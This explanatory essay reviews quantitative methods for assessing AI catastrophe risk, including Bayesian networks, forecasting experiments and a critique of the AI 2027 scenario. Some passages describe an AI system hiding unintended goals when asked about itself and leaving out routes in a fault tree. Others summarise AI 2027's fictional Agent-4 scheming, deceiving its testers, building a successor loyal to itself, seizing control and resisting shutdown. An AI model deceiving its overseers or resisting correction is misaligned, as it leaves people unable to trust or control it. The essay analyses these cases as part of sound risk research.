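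Another hazard is that a narrower range of estimates can lower the expected damage even when the best guess rises. In the two scenarios where AI seemed to reduce the damage, the simulated experts did suggest that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but the team also traced the result to the shapes of the curves. For quantities, the team's formula sets the mean at (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6. Suppose the estimate without AI is 10 attackers at the lowest, 20 as the best guess and 90 at the highest, which gives a mean of 30. If a simulated expert then estimates 15, 22 and 29 attackers with AI, the mean falls to 22. The expected damage falls with it, even though the expert thinks that AI will probably attract more attackers.

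Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their model leaves out how defenders would respond. It also doesn't link the number of attackers to the probability of success, although more people would presumably try an attack if it became easier.

### A network for setting limits

AI companies have promised to act when their models become too dangerous but, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), they treat this limit as either crossed or not and define it with words such as "meaningful" and "significant". One exception is the developer Magic, whose limits include a tenfold cut in the cost of finding unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* instead proposes a Bayesian network whose final node gives probabilities for states such as "low", "high" and "intolerable".

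Their example concerns whether an employee opens a malicious email. It includes nodes for the AI system's command of language and for the company's email filter, so improvements in attack and defence both change the result. In one study they cite, fully automated phishing emails persuaded 54% of recipients to click, compared with 12% for ordinary ones, but an AI system also detected 97.25% of phishing emails without false alarms. If a filter worked that well against the automated emails, only about 1.5% of them would lead to a click, which a test of the attacker's AI alone would not show.

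The network can combine opinion with data by treating an expert's confidence as a number of imaginary cases. Suppose an expert thinks that 30% of attacks will succeed and gives this view the weight of ten cases, which counts as 3 successes in 10. If 9 of the next 10 real attacks succeed, the combined estimate is 12 in 20, or 60%. If the expert had given the view the weight of 100 cases, the estimate would have risen only to about 35%. An overconfident expert can therefore make the network slow to adjust to new data.

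Jackson and colleagues built only small illustrative networks. They found plenty of information about phishing but no standard way to turn test results into probabilities. They also accept that no network can determine how much risk is intolerable, which is for society to decide.

Both proposals represent scenarios as Bayesian networks, and they differ mainly in the questions an analyst can answer with them. In the SaferAI version, by Murray and colleagues, each step depends only on the previous one and on the benchmark score. An analyst can use it to calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but not to reason backwards from an observed success to its likely causes. Jackson and colleagues want a network that allows this backward reasoning, which would require many more probabilities. So far, only the SaferAI method has produced estimates.

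Neither team has yet estimated the risk of losing control of an AI system. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover it, but there is no meaningful "damage without AI" to use as a baseline. There is also no shared catalogue of the steps involved, like the catalogue of hackers' tactics that both teams use for cyberattacks.

A third method does not use exact figures. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapted it for AI from the probabilistic risk assessment used for nuclear reactors. According to the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, assessors work through a list of a system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting and possible areas of impact, and trace routes to harm forwards and backwards. Assessors then place each risk in a broad band of likelihood and severity. Murray and colleagues describe the bands as spanning orders of magnitude, which seems about as precise as the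 evidence allows for most AI catastrophes.

The earlier MTAIR project (Modeling Transformative AI Risks) had a wider scope. Its team used decision-analysis software to draw one connected diagram of the main hypotheses in the whole debate, including how fast AI might improve and whether developers would notice its flaws. When the team published the diagram in 2022, it had not yet added experts' probabilities.

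### Does splitting an estimate make it better?

All these methods assume that people estimate parts better than wholes. In 1975, the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong and two colleagues reported that people estimated unfamiliar quantities more accurately when they answered several simpler questions than when they guessed directly. Someone who has no idea how many car tyres a country buys in a year may still have sensible guesses for how many cars it has and how long a tyre lasts.

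In later experiments, published in 1994, Armstrong and the psychologist Donald MacGregor found that splitting improved estimates of quantities that were both extreme and very uncertain, but often made estimates of other quantities less accurate. This may be because splitting replaces one error with several. Several smaller errors that partly cancel out are an improvement when a direct guess might be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but not when it is already fairly good.

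These experiments used quantities with known answers, so they are only loosely relevant to Carlsmith's premises. Most of his premises concern unprecedented events, whereas people have seen the things they estimate in a tyre calculation. His total may still be uncertain enough to benefit from splitting, but his errors may all be in the same direction because they come from one person's general view of AI. If all six probabilities were a tenth too low, their product would be just over half the correct value.

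Murray and colleagues give two more reasons for caution about splitting a question into parts. First, an expert asked whether a state's hackers could break into a network may draw on knowledge of how often they succeed by any method, but a list of particular methods will leave some out. Second, when several experts estimate small parts, each may imagine a different attack, and the combined figure then describes no attack that could actually happen. The team therefore keeps splitting until an expert can estimate each part, but stops where there is data on how often a step succeeds but not on how it is done. Many participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that the available evidence justifies very detailed models.

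### Which numbers matter

Sensitivity analysis changes one figure at a time to see how far the result moves. In a simple product, a 10% increase in any factor raises the total by 10%, so a factor's importance depends on how uncertain it is. Suppose a reader of Carlsmith thinks the last premise could be anywhere from 90% to 100%, and the third from 20% to 80%. Varying the last premise moves the total only between 4.9% and 5.4%, while varying the third moves it between 2.6% and 10.3%. This reader would do more to narrow the total by spending an hour on whether safe systems are much harder to build than by spending it on what counts as an existential catastrophe.

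Changing figures one at a time understates the total uncertainty. A reader might accept 50%, 70%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 90% as the lowest reasonable values for the six premises, and 80%, 90%, 60%, 80%, 60% and 99% as the highest. The lowest values multiply to 0.6% and the highest to 21%. A simulation that picked each value independently would rarely produce a result near either extreme, because high and low values would mostly offset each other. But someone who is wrong about how hard AI is to control is likely to be wrong about several premises at once, so the extremes are more likely than such a simulation would suggest. Quoting Carlsmith's product as 5.14% would be false precision, and even "about 5%" implies more certainty than the estimate supports.

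Rough numbers can still support a decision when models with different assumptions lead to the same choice. Since there are no past catastrophes to test the totals against, Jackson and colleagues suggest building several such models and checking whether they rank the possible safeguards in the same order. In the invented story, perfect monitoring cuts the event tree's estimate from 10.4% to 4.8%, while halving the chance of losing control cuts it to 5.2%. In the network with the common cause, the same two measures cut the estimate from 12.9% to 4.8% and 6.5% respectively. Perfect monitoring therefore reduces the estimate more in both models, although their starting estimates differ. A company choosing between the measures could act on that result, provided that the 30% chance of its executives ignoring a warning, which is used in both models, is about right.

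## Who draws the diagram: individuals, groups and language models

Murray and colleagues got very different forecasts for the same ransomware scenario from human experts and simulated ones. The choice of boxes and arrows in a diagram also depends on who draws it. Someone working alone may miss a route that a colleague would have seen, while a group may adopt whatever its most confident member draws first. In 2016 IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, asked for software that would combine structured techniques with the judgement of many people. Four university teams joined the programme, called CREATE, and two had nearly opposite ideas about how much to prescribe.

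### How BARD works

A team led from Monash University in Australia prescribed almost the whole procedure. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes software that helps beginners build a causal Bayesian network, in which each arrow stands for a direct causal influence. The software does the arithmetic. Analysts work through six steps and can return to earlier ones at any time.

1. Read the problem and note the hypotheses and the evidence.
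2. Choose the variables and the states each can take.
3. Draw arrows from causes to effects.
4. Enter the probabilities, as percentages or as phrases such as "very likely", which American analysts use for 80–95%.
5. Enter evidence and see how the other probabilities change.
6. Write a report. A template reminds analysts to include things they often leave out, such as rival hypotheses, and the software drafts sentences that explain the network's results.

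The name stands for Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi. In a Delphi exercise, people answer a question separately and anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for senior or dogmatic members to sway the rest. A review that Nicholson and colleagues cite found that Delphi groups generally made better short-term forecasts and estimates of quantities than groups that talked freely.

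BARD uses a looser version of Delphi. Analysts use pseudonyms and must attempt each step alone, but once they share their attempt, they can see the others' work, discuss it and revise their own. A facilitator then assembles the group's answer. Analysts don't have to wait for a round to end, but some of the biases Delphi is meant to prevent may return.

In a training problem that illustrates what the network adds, 1% of Olympic swimmers take banned drugs, and a test catches 95% of them but wrongly accuses 2% of the others. A swimmer named Sam tests positive twice, which raises the probability that she cheated from 1% to 32% and then to 96%. Her doctor then confirms that she was taking a permitted medicine that raises the false alarm rate to 10% and the detection rate to 98%. Out of 10,000 swimmers on this medicine, 96 of the 100 cheats would test positive twice, and so would 99 of the 9,900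 innocent swimmers. The probability that Sam cheated therefore falls to 96 in 195, or 49%.

Psychologists call this explaining away, and people find it hard to do in their heads. The same thing happened to the AI research system's false reports once a faulty stop command became a possible explanation.

### People working alone

*Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues, 2020) tested BARD without its group features. In a London laboratory, 29 people used it on three problems, including one about a cyberattack, while 30 others wrote their answers in blank Word documents. Markers gave points for correct answers and explanations. BARD users earned 48% of the available points and the comparison group earned 32%.

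The effect size was 0.85, measured by Glass's delta, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the comparison group's standard deviation. The average BARD user therefore did better than about 80% of the people without it. On the questions that asked directly for an answer, BARD users scored 48% and the comparison group scored 20%, an effect size of 1.62.

BARD users had up to three and a half hours of training, which included how to identify variables and causes. The other participants had one and a half hours of general advice on reasoning about probability, so the experiment can't show whether BARD users did better because of the software or the extra teaching.

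### What a team adds

A second experiment, reported in *Improving the production and evaluation of structural models using a Delphi process* (Crawford, Bolger and colleagues, 2020), concerned only the arrows. People with a little training drew a network's structure for each of two problems. They then rated six other people's structures and could revise their own. Both the revised structures and the top-rated ones were closer to the correct answer than the first attempts. Rating worked better than revising and seemed quicker, so a group short of time might do well to vote on its members' diagrams before trying to merge them.

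Participants were not quite working as a group, because the researchers had selected the six structures in advance from those of earlier participants. Participants also chose their variables from a list, which removes the step where people are most likely to leave something out.

*Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb and colleagues, 2020) is the main test of the whole BARD system. IARPA had planned a larger trial of all four CREATE systems but stopped it early because too many volunteers dropped out. Korb and colleagues paid their participants, 198 of whom worked in 25 teams using BARD. Another 58 worked alone with Google's office software and learned pen-and-paper methods for calculating probabilities. Participants worked on three problems over five weeks. About half had left by the end, and 21 teams and 23 individuals gave complete answers to the last problem.

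| | With BARD | Without BARD | Glass's delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals (Cruz and colleagues) | 48% of points | 32% of points | 0.85 |
| Teams against individuals (Korb and colleagues) | 41% of points | 17% of points | 1.4 to 2.2, depending on the problem |

Korb and colleagues tentatively suggest that the effect in the second row was larger because of teamwork. But people who used BARD alone scored higher than the teams that used it, although two of the three problems were the same. The effect was larger mainly because the comparison group scored much lower. The London participants may also have been more able, and they worked under exam conditions for bonuses of up to £250, so comparing the two experiments can't show how much teamwork contributed.

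The effect may also come partly from how the teams chose their facilitators. Each team's facilitator was the member with the highest score on an entry quiz, which included questions on probability, and facilitators submitted about 80% of the final reports. About five members of each team took part in a typical week. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of five people is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, without any software or discussion. The quiz can't have picked out the best person every time, so this selection would explain only part of the effect, but it could be a large part. Nobody complained that a facilitator ignored the team, though nothing in the experiment prevented it.

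A fair test would also need groups working without BARD. Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate the effect of the software from that of group size, and say they could not afford to add such groups. Korb and colleagues think it highly unlikely that groups using ordinary software would have done better than groups using BARD on these problems. That is plausible, but it doesn't tell us how much of the gain groups using ordinary software would have achieved.

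Other experiments suggest that discussion and splitting a problem into parts work best together. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes groups estimating quantities, in which those told to break the problem into smaller estimates made smaller errors than those told to share their first guesses, with a modest effect size of 0.26. People who used the same method alone did not get the same benefit. A group may notice a badly chosen part that a person working alone would have multiplied into the final estimate.

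### Problems that have an answer

In the BARD experiments, each problem included every probability the analyst needed. If the researchers had turned the invented story into such a problem, they would have supplied all the figures for monitoring and control. BARD would then have helped people reach 12.9% instead of the 10.4% they would get by ignoring the common cause.

Korb and colleagues compare the software to a calculator, which correctly combines whatever numbers it is given. Someone assessing a real AI company would have to supply those numbers. Like the LSAT questions and the four tribes, the BARD problems can't show whether people would notice a missing route.

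Korb and colleagues also expected BARD's advantage to grow when they made the problems harder by adding evidence. It grew a little on one problem and not detectably on the other. The experiments are therefore good evidence that beginners can use a network to make their probabilities logically coherent, but they provide little evidence about calibration or coverage.

### SWARM and the use of stories

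By contrast, the University of Melbourne team's SWARM platform would encourage natural debate instead of forcing analysts into a formal logical structure, according to the trade publication GCN (2017). Tim van Gelder, who had spent years promoting argument maps, helped lead the project.

Members of a SWARM team write rival analyses of the same problem, comment on one another's drafts and vote for the best. Their optional tools include several structured techniques. Hunt Lab's *The SWARM Platform* explains that a few members usually do most of the analysis while others review drafts, find sources or edit.

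The lab reports that SWARM improved the quality of analysis by more than one standard deviation "in the right conditions", and that IARPA chose only this project for the programme's second phase. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* describes a large study in which professional analysts worked in groups on the platform and also used their organisations' normal methods. The results favoured the platform. As with BARD, this comparison can't separate the benefit of the platform from the benefit of working with more people. It also doesn't compare SWARM with BARD, and IARPA abandoned the trial that would have done so.

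A third CREATE team compared flexible and rigid methods in an experiment reported in *Flexible versus structured support for reasoning* (Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues, 2021). Some participants reasoned without help, some followed a technique with a fixed order of steps, and some used a version that let them choose their own order. Participants who used the flexible version reasoned best. This counts against a long compulsory procedure, but less against BARD, whose users can move back and forth between steps.

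SWARM also recorded what analysts wrote to one another as they worked. *The role of narrative in collaborative reasoning and intelligence analysis* (Saletta, Kruger and colleagues, 2020) studied two teams of 17 trainee analysts from an Australian agency. The teams had to judge which of four suspects had taken part in a bombing in a fictional country. Police had found one suspect's DNA on a soldering iron in a bomb workshop.

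The analysts mostly proposed very short stories and looked for what each one required. One suggested that the suspect's DNA had reached the iron through a friend, because the two men had shared a water pipe the night before. Another replied that this was possible only if the friend had gone down to the workshop afterwards. Both teams included the explanation and its condition in their reports.

The second analyst was checking for what Goldratt's followers call cause insufficiency, without using a diagram or knowing the rule. Short stories can therefore help people find missing conditions if someone else is there to question the story. In the experiments on the conjunction fallacy, by contrast, each person read a finished story alone. The study by Saletta and colleagues shows how people reason together, but it had no comparison group and did not measure whether the stories made the teams more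 accurate.

In April 2020, about 100 researchers from Australian universities also used SWARM on a real policy question. They spent three weeks comparing ways of relaxing COVID-19 restrictions, and sent the resulting report to the health minister. IARPA presents this as an example of the programme's value. The exercise shows that a large group can produce a complicated analysis quickly, but nobody knows what the same people would have written without the platform.

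### Choosing the events worth forecasting

BARD and SWARM help people analyse a question they already have. An analyst of AI catastrophe also has to decide which earlier events to ask about. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, tested a way of finding these events. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network that leads from near-term events to a distant outcome. In this study, the outcome was human extinction caused by AI before 2100. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) defines extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000 people.

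The researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). They asked each which earlier events would most change their view of the risk, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. For each question, eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of the final outcome both if the event happened and if it did not.

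These answers show how informative a question is. Suppose a forecaster thinks the final outcome has a probability of 2%. An event with a 10% chance of happening would raise this to 11%, and its absence would lower it to 1%. The forecaster would move by 9 points one time in ten and by 1 point the other nine times, an average of

0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 points.

A more dramatic event might raise the estimate to 50% but have only a 1% chance of happening. Its absence would then lower the estimate by about half a point, so the average movement would be

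0.01 × 48 + 0.99 × 0.5 = about 1 point.

The less dramatic event is therefore the better one to ask about. The researchers' measure, called the value of information, is more elaborate but relies on the same idea. By that measure, the trees' questions that would have an answer by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025).

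The comparison favours the trees somewhat, because people who write questions for a forecasting platform are seldom trying to learn about human extinction. The measure also depends on how forecasters expect to react to an event, which may differ from how they react when it occurs. Still, an event that would hardly change anybody's estimate should get little space in a diagram, and this method finds such events before anyone has spent time on them.

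### What would change the sceptics' minds?

The same institute's 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, used conditional forecasts to look for cruxes. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* explains that the basic method is to ask people many conditional questions about one outcome and compare which earlier events matter most to each person.

The study had 22 participants. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a median probability of 20% to an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that could be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. One of the best questions was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

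Neither side moved much towards the other during the study. Resolving one of the strongest cruxes would be expected to close about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20. People with consistent probabilities can't expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average from learning the answer, because if they did, they would already have adjusted it. The gap is likely to narrow only because at least one side will turn out to have misjudged the event.

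The two groups' forecasts were closer over a much longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years by causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Part of their disagreement is therefore about how soon harm will happen and how bad it will be.

This result suggests that no single box in a diagram is likely to explain the whole dispute. Cruxes may still be useful, since many small ones could add up, and the study considered only those that events could settle by 2030. But if two people disagree about how quickly any new technology changes the world, that disagreement affects nearly every box, like a common cause in a Bayesian network. They could argue over one arrow at a time without ever discussing this broader disagreement.

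People may also draw different trees. *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that readers fill in someone else's tree with their own probabilities. If a reader's total is 3% on the borrowed tree and 12% on their own, the two trees probably leave out different things.

### Diagrams drawn by language models

Drawing these diagrams takes hours, much of it spent reading. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) built AMTAIR, a system that uses a language model to do this work. The model first turns a text into an outline of its claims and their causes. A program then lists every probability a Bayesian network with this structure would need, and the model looks for them in the text or infers them from its wording. Other software calculates the results and draws the network. A person can correct the outline before the model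 adds any probabilities.

To see how much a map depends on the mapper, Meyer asked two people to separately map the same paper on how present and near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. The two mappers agreed almost perfectly on the main boxes and arrows, but their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. Meyer thinks a reasonable reader could assign anything from 40% to 70% to the paper's statement that AI "may intensify cyber warfare".

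Two readers of one paper are a small sample, and this paper discussed its risk factors explicitly. Twardy's students couldn't agree on the conclusion of a three-sentence letter. But the pattern makes sense, since writers usually say what causes what and seldom say how often. If two analysts get different totals from the same scenario, they should first check whether they turned "may" and "likely" into different numbers.

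The two people needed four to six hours each, while AMTAIR processed the paper in under two minutes. The quality of its maps is much less clear. Meyer reports that they broadly matched the human ones, with more variation in the probabilities, but leaves systematic testing to future work. The thesis also gives a figure of 70–80% structural accuracy, but this is the level at which Meyer thinks the system would be useful, not a measured result.

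Someone should check the numbers in a diagram against the source text, because few readers will do so once a number is in a box under an author's name. In one of the thesis's own examples, Meyer estimates that compulsory safety certification would cut Carlsmith's 5% risk to about 1.2%, by reducing the chance that a company deploys a misaligned system from 70% to between 10% and 20%. The thesis attributes the 70% to Carlsmith's original model, but none of his six premises gives that figure.

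An earlier test, by Hosseinichimeh and colleagues in 2024, did count omissions. They gave a language model texts for which people had already drawn causal loop diagrams, and it found about 60% of the links. Today's models are far more capable, so that figure is probably out of date. But some of the difficulties Meyer describes come from the texts themselves. Authors leave assumptions unstated, and a sentence may connect two claims in a way that is lost when the model lists them separately. A faithful map of the invented story would have no box for harmful goals or for the means to pursue them, because the story mentions neither.

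Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same text can also produce different maps on different runs. Meyer suggests making several attempts and treating disagreements as signs that the text is ambiguous. An analyst could run the system ten times and label each arrow with the number of runs that include it. If an arrow appears in only four runs, a person needs to decide whether it belongs. Even an arrow that appears in all ten may be wrong, because the runs share the same model's biases. Meyer suspects, for example, that models give too much weight to whatever comes first in a document. An analyst could test this by reordering the sections and running the system again.

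### Asking an AI system about the risk from AI

A reader can check that a diagram matches the text it was extracted from by comparing each arrow with the source page, but this does not show that the diagram is right. The probability of losing control of AI cannot be checked this way either. Some systems already produce probability estimates. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes one that turns research papers into forecasting questions, splits them into parts and reconciles several language models' answers into a probability. Such a system's forecasts about the next year can be compared with what happens, but a good record on those questions would be weak evidence that its estimates are accurate for a catastrophe that has never happened.

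The answers are also less independent than they look. Language models learn from text that includes Carlsmith's report, the replies to it and thousands of arguments about both. If ten runs all put the risk near 8%, that is closer to one opinion repeated ten times than to ten experts agreeing. Using models from different companies would help a little, but they were trained on many of the same texts. Developers also train their models in how to discuss sensitive subjects, which could move the estimate up or down.

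The circularity is worst when a system is asked about itself. Suppose the company in the invented story asks its AI research system how likely it is to have goals that nobody intended. A system without such goals might honestly answer 5%, but one that had them and wanted to keep them would have good reason to give the same answer. If both would say 5%, the company learns nothing from the answer. Even an honest answer could be wrong, because a system may not know what its training has produced.

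It is safer to ask a language model for things that people can judge for themselves. In a later programme called REASON, IARPA (2022) proposed using AI to point analysts to evidence they had not considered and to show which alternative explanations had the strongest support, while the analysts continued to write the reports. A language model could similarly suggest routes missing from a fault tree. An analyst can judge each suggested route on its merits without having to trust the system. But if the system suggests nothing, the analyst shouldn't conclude that the tree is complete, because a deceptive system could deliberately leave out an important route.

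## Criticising a published scenario and checking it against events: AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario published in April 2025 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. It describes the next few years almost month by month, with benchmark scores, company revenues and numbers of chips. These details give critics much more to examine than the invented story, which nobody can check against events because it has no dates and its company doesn't exist. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within weeks.

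Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 by repeatedly asking what would happen next, then scrapping the result and starting again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people, according to their introduction. Their first ending was a catastrophe, and they then wrote a more hopeful one that branches off in October 2027. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said in an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the team knew of no good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through.

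### The scenario in ten claims

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, its Chinese rival, DeepCent, and a series of AI systems called Agent-1 to Agent-5. The table reduces the catastrophic version of the story to ten claims, and its last column shows whether AI 2027 argues for each claim or mostly assumes it.

| | Claim | Date in the story | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI systems outdo the best human programmers | March 2027 | Argument, in a forecast of timelines |
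| 2 | Automated coding makes algorithms improve about four times as fast | March 2027 | Argument, in a forecast of takeoff speed |
| 3 | Faster research produces Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human | September 2027 | Argument, in the same forecast |
| 4 | China steals Agent-2 and later stays about two months behind | From February 2027 | Argument for the theft, rougher estimates for the gap |
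| 5 | Training gives Agent-4 goals its developers did not intend | September 2027 | Argument, in a forecast of AI goals |
| 6 | Neither people nor weaker AI systems can properly follow what Agent-4 is doing | September 2027 | Partly argument |
| 7 | Tests still reveal signs that it is deceiving them | September 2027 | Assumption |
| 8 | A committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using it | October 2027 | Assumption |
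| 9 | Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4, and nobody stops it | November 2027 | Partly argument |
| 10 | The successor and its Chinese counterpart gain control of governments and armies, and their joint replacement kills almost everyone | By mid-2030 | Mostly narrative |

The argument for claim 5 is that training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks and that, outside a narrow range of checkable facts, it can't distinguish honest answers from answers that only look honest. Agent-4 therefore learns to succeed and to look honest, and treats the company's written rules as an annoying constraint.

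The catastrophe, however, doesn't depend on claim 7, that someone finds evidence of the scheming, although the hopeful ending does. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues call it "very plausible" that the company would not catch the scheming. The committee would then have no warning to vote on, and Agent-4 could go straight to building its successor. The diagram therefore needs an arrow from claim 6 to claim 9 that bypasses claims 7 and 8.

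That ending also begins with a 6–4 vote, this time to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts, questions the copies separately and catches them in contradictory lies. It then builds new systems that reason in plain English. Two members changing their minds would switch the scenario from one ending to the other, so AI 2027 does not present either vote as inevitable.

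Several claims share a cause, so multiplying ten separate probabilities would underestimate the probability of the whole scenario. If AI research accelerates very quickly, Agent-4 is more likely to arrive on time, to be hard to follow and to be able to shape its successor. Someone who expects slow progress will doubt all of these claims, and may argue over each without noticing that the disagreement is always about speed. The race with China also affects both the vote in claim 8 and the armies' willingness to hand control to AI in claim 10.

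### Where the criticisms belong

The most detailed attack on the arithmetic came from a blogger called titotal and concerned the timelines model behind claim 1. The model extrapolated a measure from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. This measure, the time horizon, is the length of coding task that AI can complete reliably, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. In one version of the model, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, then even an infinite number of doublings takes only

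6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months.

The curve therefore reaches any horizon within five years, however short the horizon is today and however long a task full automation requires. The forecast date depends mostly on the choice of curve and little on the data. A reader of the scenario asked why the team had not fitted an ordinary exponential curve, which would have given a date years later.

The team largely responded by rebuilding the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the new version, which put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, mainly because of a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. The reliance on time horizons remained a problem. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) listed "huge weaknesses" in the method: it is unclear what time horizon would amount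 to full automation, and people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve, which can change the date enormously. The update added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

This objection challenges one of the reasons for believing the claim in a node. It removes a line from the argument map but leaves the causal diagram unchanged, because a flaw in a forecasting model doesn't affect whether AI learns to code. A reader who accepts the objection should return to the probability they would have given claim 1 without the model, which need not be low. One author told readers that the team had formed its views before METR's graph of time horizons appeared.

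Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different objection in their essay "AI as Normal Technology", also published in April 2025. They distinguish between inventing a capability, turning it into products, and its adoption by people and organisations. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. This objection challenges the link between claims 3 and 10. Someone could accept that Agent-4 is brilliant at research and still doubt that its successor would be running armies and factories a year or two later.

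AI 2027 partly answers this objection. The events in claims 1 to 3 take place inside a single company, which doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt its systems. Governments later waive their usual rules in special economic zones because each fears the other, and by the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million robots a month. AI 2027 acknowledges that factories have never converted to new products that quickly, but argues that it is plausible because superintelligent systems would direct every step, even telling workers over their phones where to put each part. The main disagreement is over whether fear of a rival and better management can shorten adoption from decades to a year, and neither side has a close precedent.

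The AI Futures Project has also questioned its own assumptions. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong competitors only a month behind, instead of a comfortable lead over other American companies. OpenBrain therefore has more to lose from any slowdown, and claim 8 no longer depends on China. The new scenario also explores what might happen if Agent-4 resisted shutdown, which challenges a node in the hopeful ending.

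Other complaints concern the date in the title. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's authors, says that Kokotajlo's median for the start of rapid self-improvement moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and that others on the team had later dates. It suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about one future in five would move faster. The scenario's website now also explains that 2027 was the most likely single year and that the medians were somewhat later. Showing that 2027 is unlikely therefore does not contradict the authors, though a critic might reasonably object to the title.

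Some objections can't be placed on the diagram because they reject AI 2027's framing. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence is a single scale on which machines could far surpass people. If they are right, an analyst can't simply lower the probability of claim 3, because "better than any human" is the wrong kind of description. The analyst would have to rewrite the later claims in other terms, such as what each system has permission to do.

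*SE Gyges response to AI 2027* attacks the authors' outlook and the story's effect on readers. Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns, but the critic thinks someone who leaves for that reason probably still shares most of the company's view of which concerns are legitimate. The critic also says that readers treat the scenario as a recommendation, whatever its authors intended. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in their introduction that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aim for accuracy. All ten claims could be true even if the critic is right about the authors. An analyst could add the effect on readers to the diagram as an arrow, since officials who come to see a race as inevitable may be more likely to vote for one.

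### Comparing three views of the future

Readers may struggle to find where AI 2027 diverges from "AI as Normal Technology" or *Gradual Disempowerment*. In 2026 the Compact Institute, a policy group, began mapping such accounts as linked claims to locate these differences. It distinguishes a world model, which is a structure of causes, from a scenario, which is one path through that structure. By these definitions, the two endings of AI 2027 are two scenarios in one world model.

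In its first maps, the institute compares the accounts in pairs. It finds that "AI as Normal Technology" and *Gradual Disempowerment* first diverge over whether defensive AI becomes stronger than offensive AI over time. On its reading, "AI as Normal Technology" expects adoption to lag behind innovation, while *Gradual Disempowerment* expects competition between states to speed adoption up. The institute also compares AI 2027 with a scenario in which AI investment is a bubble. One crux it identifies within AI 2027 is whether the United States and China strike a deal, because a deal would determine the limits on training the most powerful systems. It also asks what would happen to the decisive advantage that AI 2027 gives the leading country if adoption lagged behind capability.

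These cruxes are a useful start, but two of them need further splitting. Whether defence beats offence and whether organisations adopt AI quickly are separate questions. Defensive tools could be excellent and still go unused for years, so two readers could agree about one question and disagree about the other.

The claim about a deal is also too vague. In the catastrophic ending, the two countries make a deal in 2029. They agree to replace their AI systems with a new one meant to serve everyone, but the old systems design the new one to serve themselves. A forecaster who asked only whether the countries would reach an agreement would count this as the safe outcome. A better question would be whether they agree on limits that people can verify without relying on the AI systems themselves.

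The published maps are illustrations without probabilities, and the institute plans to revise them with the people who wrote the original accounts. The main test will be whether Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI 2027 team recognise their own views on the map and agree about where those views differ.

### The authors' scorecard for 2025

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They found that measurable progress had been roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. By July, with more data, they put it at about 75%. They thought most of the descriptive predictions were on pace, including that AI agents would be impressive but struggle to gain widespread use.

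| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| A training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's | Yes | Probably not |

AI 2027 predicted that the benchmark score would rise by 13 points, but it rose by only 2.5, so the miss is bigger than it looks. The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are combined. Grouping them into categories gives between 58% and 66%, while treating every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The writers prefer the lower figures, which is to their credit since they were assessing their own work.

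Lifland and Kokotajlo found that coding time horizons grew at 1.04 times the rate predicted by a typical run of their 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the rate predicted by the curve on a graph they had originally shared. That curve contained an error. Supporters and critics of the scenario could each cite the number that suits them, which is a good reason for forecasters to publish the exact figures behind a graph in advance.

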